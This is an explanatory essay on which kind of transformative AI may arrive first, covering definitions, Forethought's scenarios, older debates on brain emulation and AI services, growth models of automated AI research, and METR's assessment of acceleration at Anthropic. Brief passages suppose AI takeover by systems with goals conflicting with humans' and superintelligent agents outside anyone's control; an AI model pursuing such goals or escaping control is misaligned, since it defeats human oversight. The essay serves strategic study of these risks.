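# The First Type of Transformative AI: What It Might Be and Why It Matters for Strategy

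## What the question means and why it is asked

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes large, lasting change across society. It could take over most paid work, speed up science, break into the world's computer systems, change how people form their beliefs, or give a government or company far more power. These changes could arrive at different times, so some researchers ask which kind of transformative AI will come first and whether the likely order should affect what people do today.

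People ask this question because many plans for advanced AI assume that it will arrive in a world much like the present one. In *The first type of transformative AI*, Lizka Vaintrob of the research organisation Forethought calls this assumption "present reality + AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. Vaintrob thinks the assumption could be a big mistake, because earlier and weaker AI may have changed the world by the time AGI arrives. Much of today's preparation could then turn out to be nearly useless. Planners might wish they had prepared for governments that cannot keep up, or for a public willing to back much stronger action on AI than anyone had drafted.

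There are two reasons to assume that AGI will arrive in a world like today's. Such a world is the easiest to reason about in detail, and it is the most likely setting if AGI comes very soon. The assumption becomes a problem when planners forget that they have made it.

### How large a change counts

The best-known definition of transformative AI comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. There Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described it as AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, under which AI qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

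- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive a change of that size.
- It can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a change, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

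This is a very high bar. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because it sounds like the "4th industrial revolution" of business talk, which usually means something much smaller. Its note includes charts of six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the industrial revolution was followed by a much larger change than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars were.

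Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, thought the existing definitions of transformative AI were too vague and divided the concept into three levels. All three involve what they call practically irreversible change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. They give the example of electricity, since removing it now would very likely kill many people by disrupting healthcare and trade. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is.

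- *Narrowly transformative AI* could permanently change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- *Transformative AI*, with no adverb, could change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. One sign of it would be a rise in productivity across the whole economy.
- *Radically transformative AI* could do all that and also shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Karnofsky's standard sits at about this level.

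What counts as the first transformative AI depends on which of these standards is used. AI surveillance, which both works discuss, is an example. Suppose a government uses AI to watch its citizens so closely that organised opposition becomes impossible, while the economy and daily life elsewhere carry on as before. By Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's standard, this could be narrowly transformative, and they think wider use of existing technology might be enough to cause it. The first transformative AI would then be one that changed politics. By Karnofsky's standard, the surveillance would probably not count unless it went on to reshape civilisation, and the first transformative AI would be something later, perhaps AI that automates science.

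Some economists use an even stricter definition. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reserves the term for AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. The paper then quotes Karnofsky's definition, although AI that can do the work behind about half of jobs or wages could meet his detailed version. If only full automation counts, there is only one type of transformative AI, and the question of which type comes first does not arise.

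A very low bar also makes the question trivial, because small changes nearly always come before big ones. The useful bar lies somewhere in between, at changes large enough to alter who holds power, what people can do and which plans still work, whether or not they show up in growth statistics.

### Ability is a separate matter from effect

AGI is defined by what a system can do and transformative AI by its effects on the world, so one could exist without the other. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, lists several transformations that would not need highly capable AGI. In one, a totalitarian state uses AI to defeat its rivals and then stays in power indefinitely. In another, narrow AI makes energy so abundant that poverty ends.

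The converse, AGI without much transformation, is harder to judge because people cannot agree on whether AGI exists. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced that the AGI era had begun, as Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, agreed that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, tied the claim to a specific definition or test. Tests would not settle the disagreement either. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that kept its reasoning from one request to the next.

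Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, attributes part of the confusion about AGI to mixing up generality with level of intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. By some older definitions AGI arrived years ago, and by others current systems still lack something essential. Ben Goertzel, one of the field's pioneers, told Musser that Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster. That speed matters to the question of which type of transformative AI comes first, since a large enough gain could transform an economy without any new kind of ability.

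A few other terms recur in this debate. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build even better AI. If the loop runs fast enough, it leads to an intelligence explosion, or very fast growth in AI ability. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its invention to wide and effective use, which can take anywhere from weeks to decades.

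### Three dates for one capability

The question "when will AI be able to do this?" has more than one answer because of diffusion, the gradual spread of a capability into use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, separates three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later it becomes part of widely used products or workflows. Later still, it starts to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

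People who forecast different stages can seem to disagree when they do not. Sarma and colleagues note that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. The survey predates today's models. The time AI takes to spread through the economy can't be assumed to explain the whole 69-year gap, because the answers also changed considerably with the wording of the questions.

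In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues contrast this with software, which can spread almost at once through the cloud. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months of its launch. They add that very capable AI might help to deploy itself. But ChatGPT's growth shows how quickly a capability can get from the laboratory into wide use, while the delay with electricity came after adoption, as factories learned to use it well. Rapid adoption of AI therefore doesn't prove that productivity gains will follow quickly.

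The gaps can also reverse the order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI able to run a medical clinic exists in 2027 but takes ten years to get past licensing rules and patients' habits. AI able to steer a swarm of military drones exists in 2029 but takes only one year to be adopted, because an army can order its adoption. The drone AI would then be in use in 2030, seven years before the clinic AI, despite being developed two years later.

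For most purposes the third date is the one that matters, but dangerous capabilities can have serious consequences before many people use them. Sarma and colleagues therefore want safety and security measures timed to the first date. They think labour and education policy can wait until economic effects appear. Open Philanthropy also notes that by 1810 the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed, although most people had yet to feel them. If AI works the same way, the last good moment to influence a change could come well before anyone can measure it.

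### Forethought's candidates and paths

Vaintrob and two co-authors, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut, set out the question of order most directly in Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025). They sort possible early changes into five groups:

- Economic: faster growth, advanced robots in factories and homes, energy shortages or gluts, and teams of humans and AI that outperform humans in many industries.
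- Scientific: faster medical research, faster technological development generally, and the automation of AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion.
- Epistemic, meaning to do with knowledge and belief: forecasts about strategy that become as routine as weather forecasts, personalised misinformation (or defences against it), and new ways for people to coordinate decisions.
- Power and influence: mass unemployment, more centralised control of armies, shifts in power between states or between states and companies, and wide access to dangerous knowledge about, say, biological or cyber weapons. A stronger democracy with better oversight is on this list too.
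- Roughly existential: AI systems that may deserve moral consideration, emulations of human brains that strain the idea of a person, and a takeover by AI whose goals conflict with those of humans.

The list mixes causes with consequences. For instance, mass unemployment is listed under power and influence, but any mass unemployment would result from the economic changes in the first group. A single technology could therefore set off changes in several of the five groups, so they are not separate candidates for what comes first.

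Forethought then sketches three hypothetical paths. In the *silent intelligence explosion*, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough starts a rapid intelligence explosion. The world suddenly faces superintelligent agents, possibly outside anyone's control, while its institutions are still much like today's.

In the *turbocharged economy* scenario, society gets more warning. AI systems take on larger and larger tasks and drive growth across many sectors, and people learn by trial and error to live with agents of roughly human ability. Some people become extremely rich while many others lose their jobs. Research speeds up in every field but still needs humans, and society has to absorb one new technology after another. An intelligence explosion begins in earnest only after all this.

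On the *epistemics first* path, AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. Forethought likens it to infrastructure, which runs in the background while other things depend on it. AI increasingly determines what people see and trust, and more capable agents later connect to the same systems. This could help those who use the right systems understand their strategic situation better than anyone can today, or it could lead to people being misled by their own assistants. The three authors suspect that these changes will come before agentic superintelligence, though they are more confident that the question matters than that their answer is right.

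These paths are simplifications. *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, the newsletter edition from Forethought, warns in a footnote that the changes will mostly not be discrete events. Several may build at once, at different speeds, so describing a sequence means picking a threshold for each change and comparing the dates on which the world crosses them. The same edition puts the number of people who used chatbots at least weekly in late 2025 at about a billion, but nobody could show that this use has become a transformation, or name the day it did.

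### Why the order might matter

Early changes could affect who has power, how people think about AI and what tools they have, all of which would influence later changes. Forethought also argues that people today may have more influence over the early changes, which they can predict better, and that people in the future can work on the later ones. On this view, anyone who prepares only for AGI is relying, often without noticing, on something close to the silent path. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone had raised a similar issue years before. Steam power began with limited uses and eventually led to the industrial revolution, whereas nuclear weapons transformed warfare but did not lead, at least directly, to broader change. Radical change might also come without a smaller change first to serve as a warning, which would require very different preparation. These distinctions are of little use unless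 someone can predict the order of changes with some reliability, which Forethought admits is hard. It suggests factors for judging the order, such as technical requirements and speed of adoption, and sets different priorities for each path.

The six strongest candidates to come first are AI that does AI research, AI that does ordinary work across the economy, AI that does mathematics and science, AI that finds and exploits flaws in software and ciphers, AI that changes how people form beliefs and make decisions, and AI used by armies and governments. Brain emulation, from Forethought's last group, belongs to an older debate about the order in which powerful technologies should arrive.

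## Brain emulation, nanotechnology and earlier debates about the order

Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular human brain in fine detail and running a model of its cells on a computer. If the model were good enough, it would think like the person it came from. In 2014 this looked like a serious rival to ordinary AI. That year the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, used it as a worked example of a question about order, asking whether the world would be safer if emulations came before AI and, if so, whether anyone should try to bring that about.

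The general principle already had a name, *differential technological development*, which Nielsen (2024) traces to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. The idea is to slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speed up those that protect against such threats. A common objection is that this is futile because someone will eventually build anything that is possible. Bostrom pointed out that scientists rarely make this argument when a government offers to increase their funding. Even if every possible technology does eventually arrive, it still matters when it arrives, who builds it and in what circumstances, and funding can affect all three.

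### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

In his simplest case, Bostrom compared superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule and could produce new kinds of weapons. Both are dangerous, but a well-built superintelligence could help control nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would not make superintelligence safer. Humanity would therefore face both sets of risks, one after the other, if nanotechnology came first, but only the risks of superintelligence if superintelligence came first.

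Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 20% risk. Humanity then has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe if superintelligence comes first, but a 72% chance (0.9 × 0.8) if nanotechnology does.

That calculation assumes that superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives, and Bostrom doubted this. Researchers had only recently started working on how to control a superintelligence, so a few more decades might help a lot. In the example, it would be better to develop nanotechnology first if the extra years cut the risk from superintelligence below about 11%. So Bostrom's preference for superintelligence before nanotechnology was not a reason to want superintelligence soon.

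The danger of waiting depends on the kind of risk. A *state risk* comes from being in a dangerous condition and grows with the time spent in it. Asteroids and nuclear war between rival states are both state risks. If the risk is *r* per year, the total over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*, so a yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to about 1% over a decade. A *step risk* comes from a single transition, such as crossing a minefield. Knowing where the mines are would reduce the danger, but crossing twice as fast would not halve it. Bostrom thought that superintelligence might be a step risk if it arrived quickly. He also judged today's state risks to be low, so a ten-year delay would add little risk and could leave people much better prepared.

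*Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises Kenzi Amodei's objection to the view that waiting carried little risk. There are about 10^22 stars within view and no sign of any alien civilisation, so there must be at least one step between the birth of a star and a civilisation that spreads through space that almost nothing gets past. If that step is still ahead of humanity, something tends to stop civilisations at about our stage or later. It probably isn't runaway AI, since an AI that spread across the stars would be as visible as a civilisation that did. Other dangers, perhaps ones nobody has thought of, would then deserve more weight, and waiting would be riskier than Bostrom supposed. This is a fairly weak reason to hurry, because the hard step may be behind us, perhaps at the origin of life.

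What people would do with the extra time also matters. Some problems take years of experience to solve. Bostrom's example was a new weapon that made every later war far more dangerous, so the world would need time to learn to avoid war. Controlling a superintelligence depends more on foresight and reasoning, so cleverer researchers could make the same progress in fewer years.

These arguments concern humanity's long-run interests. People alive today have a more selfish reason to prefer faster progress, since nearly all of them will die within a century unless some radical technology saves them.

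### The case for emulation first

Emulations seem to have three safety advantages over AI. People already know a lot about what human minds can and cannot do, and an emulation might inherit human motives. The transition might also be slower, because an emulation would use computing power less efficiently than a purpose-built AI could, leaving less spare hardware for a sudden jump.

Bostrom had doubts about each of these. Understanding ordinary minds isn't enough to predict how a mind will behave after engineers make it much smarter. Copying a person's values might require a very exact model, and even a perfect copy of a decent person could change when offered the chance to rule the world. Bostrom also saw no clear reason to expect a slow transition, and *Superintelligence 27* adds that progress in emulation might be unusually abrupt.

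A bigger problem is that a world of emulations would still have to go through a second risky transition, to AI, which Bostrom expected to be the more powerful technology in the end. That transition should be safer for emulations than it would be for us, because they could be fast, numerous and perhaps cleverer than ordinary people. Bostrom imagined a project with a six-month lead whose emulations ran at 100,000 times human speed. If they were cooperative and had enough hardware, they would have the equivalent of 50,000 years to work on safe AI before any rival caught up. Still, as with nanotechnology, developing emulation first would reduce the total risk only if it made the later transition safer by more than the risk it added, and Bostrom could not tell whether it would.

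Another danger is that researchers trying to emulate a brain might learn enough about how its parts work for someone to build brain-like, or neuromorphic, AI before anyone managed a full emulation. Bostrom called this a *technology coupling*, in which developing one technology tends to lead to another. He thought neuromorphic AI was probably more dangerous than AI designed from scratch, because its builders could copy pieces of biology without understanding how the whole system worked, and it would not have human motives by default. So even if emulation is safer than AI, funding brain research for that reason could produce what Bostrom considered probably the most dangerous of the three technologies.

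Bostrom concluded that promoting emulation makes most sense for someone who is very pessimistic about controlling AI, is not too worried about neuromorphic AI or a second transition, expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time, and wants superintelligence neither very early nor very late.

### Hanson's economy of emulations

The economist Robin Hanson focused more on what would happen if emulations came first than on whether they should. In *The Age of Em*, he calls them "ems" and describes how an employer could train one for a job and then copy it a million times. Once ems were cheap enough, perhaps within a century, they would displace humans in most jobs.

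Hanson thought people could emulate a brain without first understanding how it works. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he compared this to running an old program on a new computer. A programmer can write an emulator that makes the new machine behave like the old one without knowing how the program works. Emulating a brain would take cheap computers, detailed enough scans and good models of every type of brain cell.

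Hanson expected most ems to descend from a few hundred people, or perhaps a thousand, according to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book. Each original could have billions of copies. Because copying is so easy, competition would push wages down to the cost of running an em. Ordinary humans would retire and live off their fast-growing investments.

In an article for Angle Journal (2015), Hanson divided history into ages of foraging, farming and industry. Growth became more than a hundred times faster at each transition. If the pattern holds, the economy of the next age will double every month or faster. At one doubling a month, it would become about 4,000 times larger in a year. Bryan Caplan, another economist, replied on Econlib (2016) that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that Hanson had none. Caplan has a point, because three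 ages contain only two transitions, which are too few to show much of a pattern.

Hanson also expected human-level AI, but only after ems. He estimated that at past rates of progress, ordinary AI would need two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield. Three centuries is about twenty doublings of the world economy at today's pace of one every fifteen years. If ems arrive halfway through and AI progress keeps pace with economic growth, the remaining ten doublings would take ten months, at one a month. On this view, anyone planning in the 2010s for AI's arrival was planning for the wrong world, because AI would arrive in a civilisation of ems.

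### Drexler's services

Both Bostrom and Hanson pictured the first powerful machine minds as individuals of some kind. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, disagreed. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed that general intelligence would first appear as a large collection of specialised services, a model he called *comprehensive AI services*.

A service does a limited task with limited resources in a limited time. Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and human psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to turn one text into another, which doesn't require a long-term plan.

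Drexler based his argument about order on how people build AI. Research and development consists of many smaller tasks, such as choosing a design or testing a system. AI services can take these over one at a time, and each improvement speeds up the rest. This could produce an intelligence explosion without any single system that rewrites itself. One service would develop new services, so the collection could eventually cover any task. Drexler therefore expected superhuman services to come before any general agent with its own broad goals. People could use the services to build defences against such agents, and would have little reason to want the agents.

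In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) accepted the first part of this, finding it plausible that services would replace humans in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But Ngo disagreed about what would happen next, arguing that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks don't split neatly into parts. To write the essay, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it along the way, and it isn't obvious how separate services would share that work. Humans also use the same mental abilities for most of what they do, so merging services that need the same abilities would probably be more efficient.

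Competition would push in the same direction. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategy or on another AI's way of carrying it out, a company has little reason to keep the executive. The company could end up with one system pursuing an open-ended goal such as raising shareholder value. Ngo reported that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous.

Rohin Shah (2019) took a similar view in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*. Shah expected AI services to come first because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But in computer vision and language, systems trained on a whole task at once had beaten systems assembled from parts, and Shah expected the same to happen with AI services.

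In the comments on that summary, Wei Dai asked what would stop somebody from building an agent out of services, or using services to design one, as soon as they could. This may be the most important question for anyone interested in the order of arrival, because Drexler's plan needs a gap between powerful services and general agents that is long enough to build the defences. A lead of only a few months would be of little use. Shah thought that long-term planning might need a further conceptual breakthrough, but agreed that Drexler's case for this was not strong enough to convince everyone.

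### Kokotajlo's catalogue

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (2020) lists 47 pre-AGI changes that seemed plausible and likely to matter for AI safety or policy. They include brain scanning, tools for persuasion, autonomous weapons, a collapse of the world economy and a world government. Letter codes show whether each might affect the timing of advanced AI, the technical difficulty of making it safe, the politics around it or the general level of chaos. Kokotajlo called the list a brainstorm and spent little time on any single entry.

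Kokotajlo and Asya Bergal added a button that generates a random future. The user gives each entry a probability that it will happen and matter for strategy before advanced AI arrives, and the program then draws a set of events. Kokotajlo once decided that his own probabilities must be too high because the futures they produced were too crazy.

The main flaw is that the button treats the entries as independent, even though a large war makes an economic collapse more likely. Kokotajlo suggested a slower method, which is to generate five years at a time, revise the probabilities based on what has "happened", and repeat until AGI arrives.

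The chance that at least one of the 47 entries occurs depends heavily on how correlated they are. If each had a 5% chance and they were independent, it would be 1 − 0.95^47, or about 91%. If they always occurred together, it would be only 5%. A long list of unlikely events can therefore show that the world will probably change, but only if the events are fairly independent.

Kokotajlo had written that almost everyone agreed the world would be importantly different by the time advanced AGI arrived. When he posted the list on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, one commenter saw no strong reason to assume this and expected by default that the world would look much the same in the ways that mattered for strategy. Kokotajlo conceded that he might have been overconfident and had generalised from the people he had talked to. He also said his bar for what counted as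 relevant was somewhat low. The disagreement was therefore partly about how large a change has to be to count, which is also a problem in defining transformative AI.

### What happened to the candidates

Brain emulation has fallen far behind. In September 2026 the research institute HHMI Janelia, with help from Google, released a map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. It covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Hobbyists soon connected the map to video games, but Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement.

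The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) puts the cost of mapping at roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on larval zebrafish, down from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm mapped. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons, would cost $8.6 trillion. Besides a map, emulation requires a model that matches how the brain behaves, and no method has yet recorded the individual signals of more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

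Hanson could still be right that emulations will arrive within a century. But ordinary AI did not need centuries to become useful across most intellectual work, so the order he expected now looks very unlikely. Influence also runs from AI to emulation research, since part of the fall in the cost of mapping brains came from AI that reconstructs neurons from microscope images. The kind of nanotechnology Bostrom described hasn't arrived either.

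Drexler's forecast did better, though not in the form he expected. Companies sell AI as services, and AI does a growing share of AI research. But one general model can translate, write code and answer medical questions, and developers can turn it into an agent. By 2023 Drexler thought that language models might make general agents easier to build than he had supposed. That leaves little room for the gap that Wei Dai questioned. Some of Kokotajlo's entries have also come true, including software that helps write code and a rush of investment. By his low bar the commenter was wrong, but it is harder to say whether any of these changes has yet altered who holds power.

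Bostrom's test for ordering two technologies is whether having the first would reduce the risk from the second by more than the first adds. The test is still useful, including for current proposals to develop protective AI sooner. The distinction between state and step risks now needs more care. Bostrom treated superintelligence as a step risk because he assumed it would arrive quickly. If AI instead spreads over many years, people will be exposed to accidents and misuse throughout, and those dangers will accumulate like a state risk.

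The hardest of these problems has become coupling, the difficulty of advancing one kind of transformative AI without advancing the others. So many abilities now come from the same general models that a company that trains a model to be a better programmer for ordinary customers also gets a better AI researcher and a better hacker.

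## AI that does AI research

In automated AI research, AI systems design, train and improve AI systems. A model that is good at this can help build the next model, which can help build the one after, so each advance could help produce further advances. This is why stories about an intelligence explosion usually start with automated AI research. It could also happen inside a single company, without waiting for customers, regulators or armies to adopt anything.

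Figures published in autumn 2026 showed how far three leading laboratories had got in using AI to do AI research. One appears to be improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Another reported no significant speed-up. What these figures imply depends on how the feedback loop between AI and AI research works and what might limit it.

### How the loop works

Researchers at an AI company look for changes that make models more capable or cheaper to run, such as a better training method or cleaner data. A researcher has an idea, writes code to test it, runs an experiment on the company's chips, and uses the results to decide what to try next. Suppose the company's own models could do all of this.

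1. The company runs many copies of its best model as researchers.
2. The copies find improvements to the company's AI software, which here means everything about its systems apart from the hardware.
3. With better software, the same chips can run more copies, or cleverer ones.
4. The larger workforce finds the next improvements, and the process repeats from step 2.

Researchers find the easiest ideas first, so each improvement takes more work than the last, and progress slows if the workforce stays the same size. Companies have so far kept up the pace by hiring more people and buying more chips.

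A standard formula from growth economics shows which of these forces wins. Let *A* be the level of software, measured by how much work a company can get out of a fixed stock of chips, and let *L* be the size of the research workforce. Then:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *k* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes software improve about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by about 30% if the workforce stays the same.

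On fixed hardware, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), so it rises over time only if λ is larger than β.

Suppose the first doubling of *A* takes a year. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the one before. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take seven and a half years instead of the ten they would take at a constant pace. With β = 0.86, each doubling takes about 1.2 times as long as the one before, and ten of them take nearly 26 years.

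Growth speeds up past the threshold, but if λ is only a little larger than β, it does so slowly enough for people to notice and respond. A sudden leap requires a wide gap between the two exponents or a large initial push.

The switch to AI researchers could provide that push. If software has been doubling once a year and AI then makes the research workforce ten times larger overnight, software starts to improve four times as fast with λ = 0.6. Even with β = 0.86, where the loop slows down, software doubles nearly eight times before growth falls back to its old rate, and this takes about four years instead of eight. A loop that eventually slows down could therefore still change a great deal first.

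Forethought's researchers call the case that needs no new hardware a *software intelligence explosion*. In a paper on how large one might be, Davidson and Houlden gave a probability of about 60% that it would produce more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and about 20% that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time. These judgments assume that AI has fully automated AI research, which no company has achieved. While people still do part of the work, *L* cannot grow as fast as *A*, and the loop is weaker than the formula suggests.

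### Whether computing power holds it back

Testing an idea about AI usually means training or running a model, which takes chips, so even a million brilliant researchers could test few ideas without them. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make this point in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, whose main claim is about the wider economy. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts it among the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

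How strong it is depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of zero means that researchers and computing power go together like nuts and bolts, so more of one is useless without more of the other. The higher the elasticity, the better extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips. If σ (sigma) is the elasticity, *C* is computing power and the two inputs start with equal shares, then:

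research input = [½ *L*^ρ + ½ *C*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With an elasticity of 0.7, ρ is about −0.43. Suppose computing power stays at 1 while researchers become free and their number grows without limit. Because ρ is negative, the term for researchers would shrink towards zero, and research input would rise only about fivefold, to (½)^(1/ρ).

The table shows the same calculation for other elasticities. Each number is the factor by which research input rises when computing power stays fixed.

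| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 17 | 512 |
| 1.0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |

On fixed hardware, a ceiling on the input prevents the loop from producing runaway growth. If a fivefold input replaces *L* in the growth formula, with λ = 0.6, software improves about 2.6 times as fast as before. Growth then slows again, because the input cannot rise further and ideas keep getting harder to find.

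The obvious weakness of this argument is that it depends heavily on the elasticity, which is uncertain. Raising the elasticity from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the ceiling from 5 to 512. No one has run a laboratory with a thousand times the usual number of researchers per chip, so any estimate has to extrapolate far beyond experience.

The ceiling on research input also depends on the researchers' share at the starting point. Equal shares would mean that, today, 1% more researchers would help about as much as 1% more computing power. But AI companies' computing power has grown much faster than their staff, so it would be a coincidence if the two were in balance now. Applying the formula with equal shares to a laboratory with today's chips and a single, slow researcher would give the absurd result that unlimited extra researchers could raise its research input only fivefold. At an elasticity of 0.7,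 the ceiling is about 17 times the current input if the researchers' share is 70%, and only 2.3 times if it is 30%.

Better researchers might also need fewer experiments. They could choose more informative ones, catch bugs before wasting a long run, or learn more from small models. Better software could also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so that one that once needed a thousand chips may need only five hundred. This last argument holds only if researchers can learn enough from small or older models. If the important discoveries come from experiments on the largest models of the day, those models will grow to use up the computing power that the efficiency gains save.

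None of these replies removes the bottleneck, but they make it hard to be confident that the ceiling is as low as five, and they leave plenty of room for a burst like the one Davidson and Houlden describe. Hardware is not fixed either. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR writing in a personal capacity, notes that computing power is currently tripling every year.

### What METR found at Anthropic

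METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do. The most direct evidence about the loop comes from its study of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

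METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that this means Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two.

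The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On this index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. When METR added models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

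The evidence from unreleased models matters a lot. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Based on the public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its model Mythos and otherwise improved at the usual rate.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training is not the cause, but it thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025.

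AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best scores on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reinforcement learning and to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and linked it to the same kind of model. Progress nearly doubled in speed then because people had found a better method, long before AI could do much research. However, METR's comparison period starts at about the same time, so the new doubling is in addition to the earlier one.

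The largest problem is that outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This may be METR's most important finding for the dispute over computing power, but readers cannot check the evidence for it.

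METR disclosed that it had not yet reached a conclusion when Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. It also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

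Even so, the study deserves more weight than a company's account of itself, because METR had already shown that it was willing to criticize Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged the evidence on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate, partly because it relied on a small and badly worded staff survey. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons.

### When Anthropic crossed its own threshold

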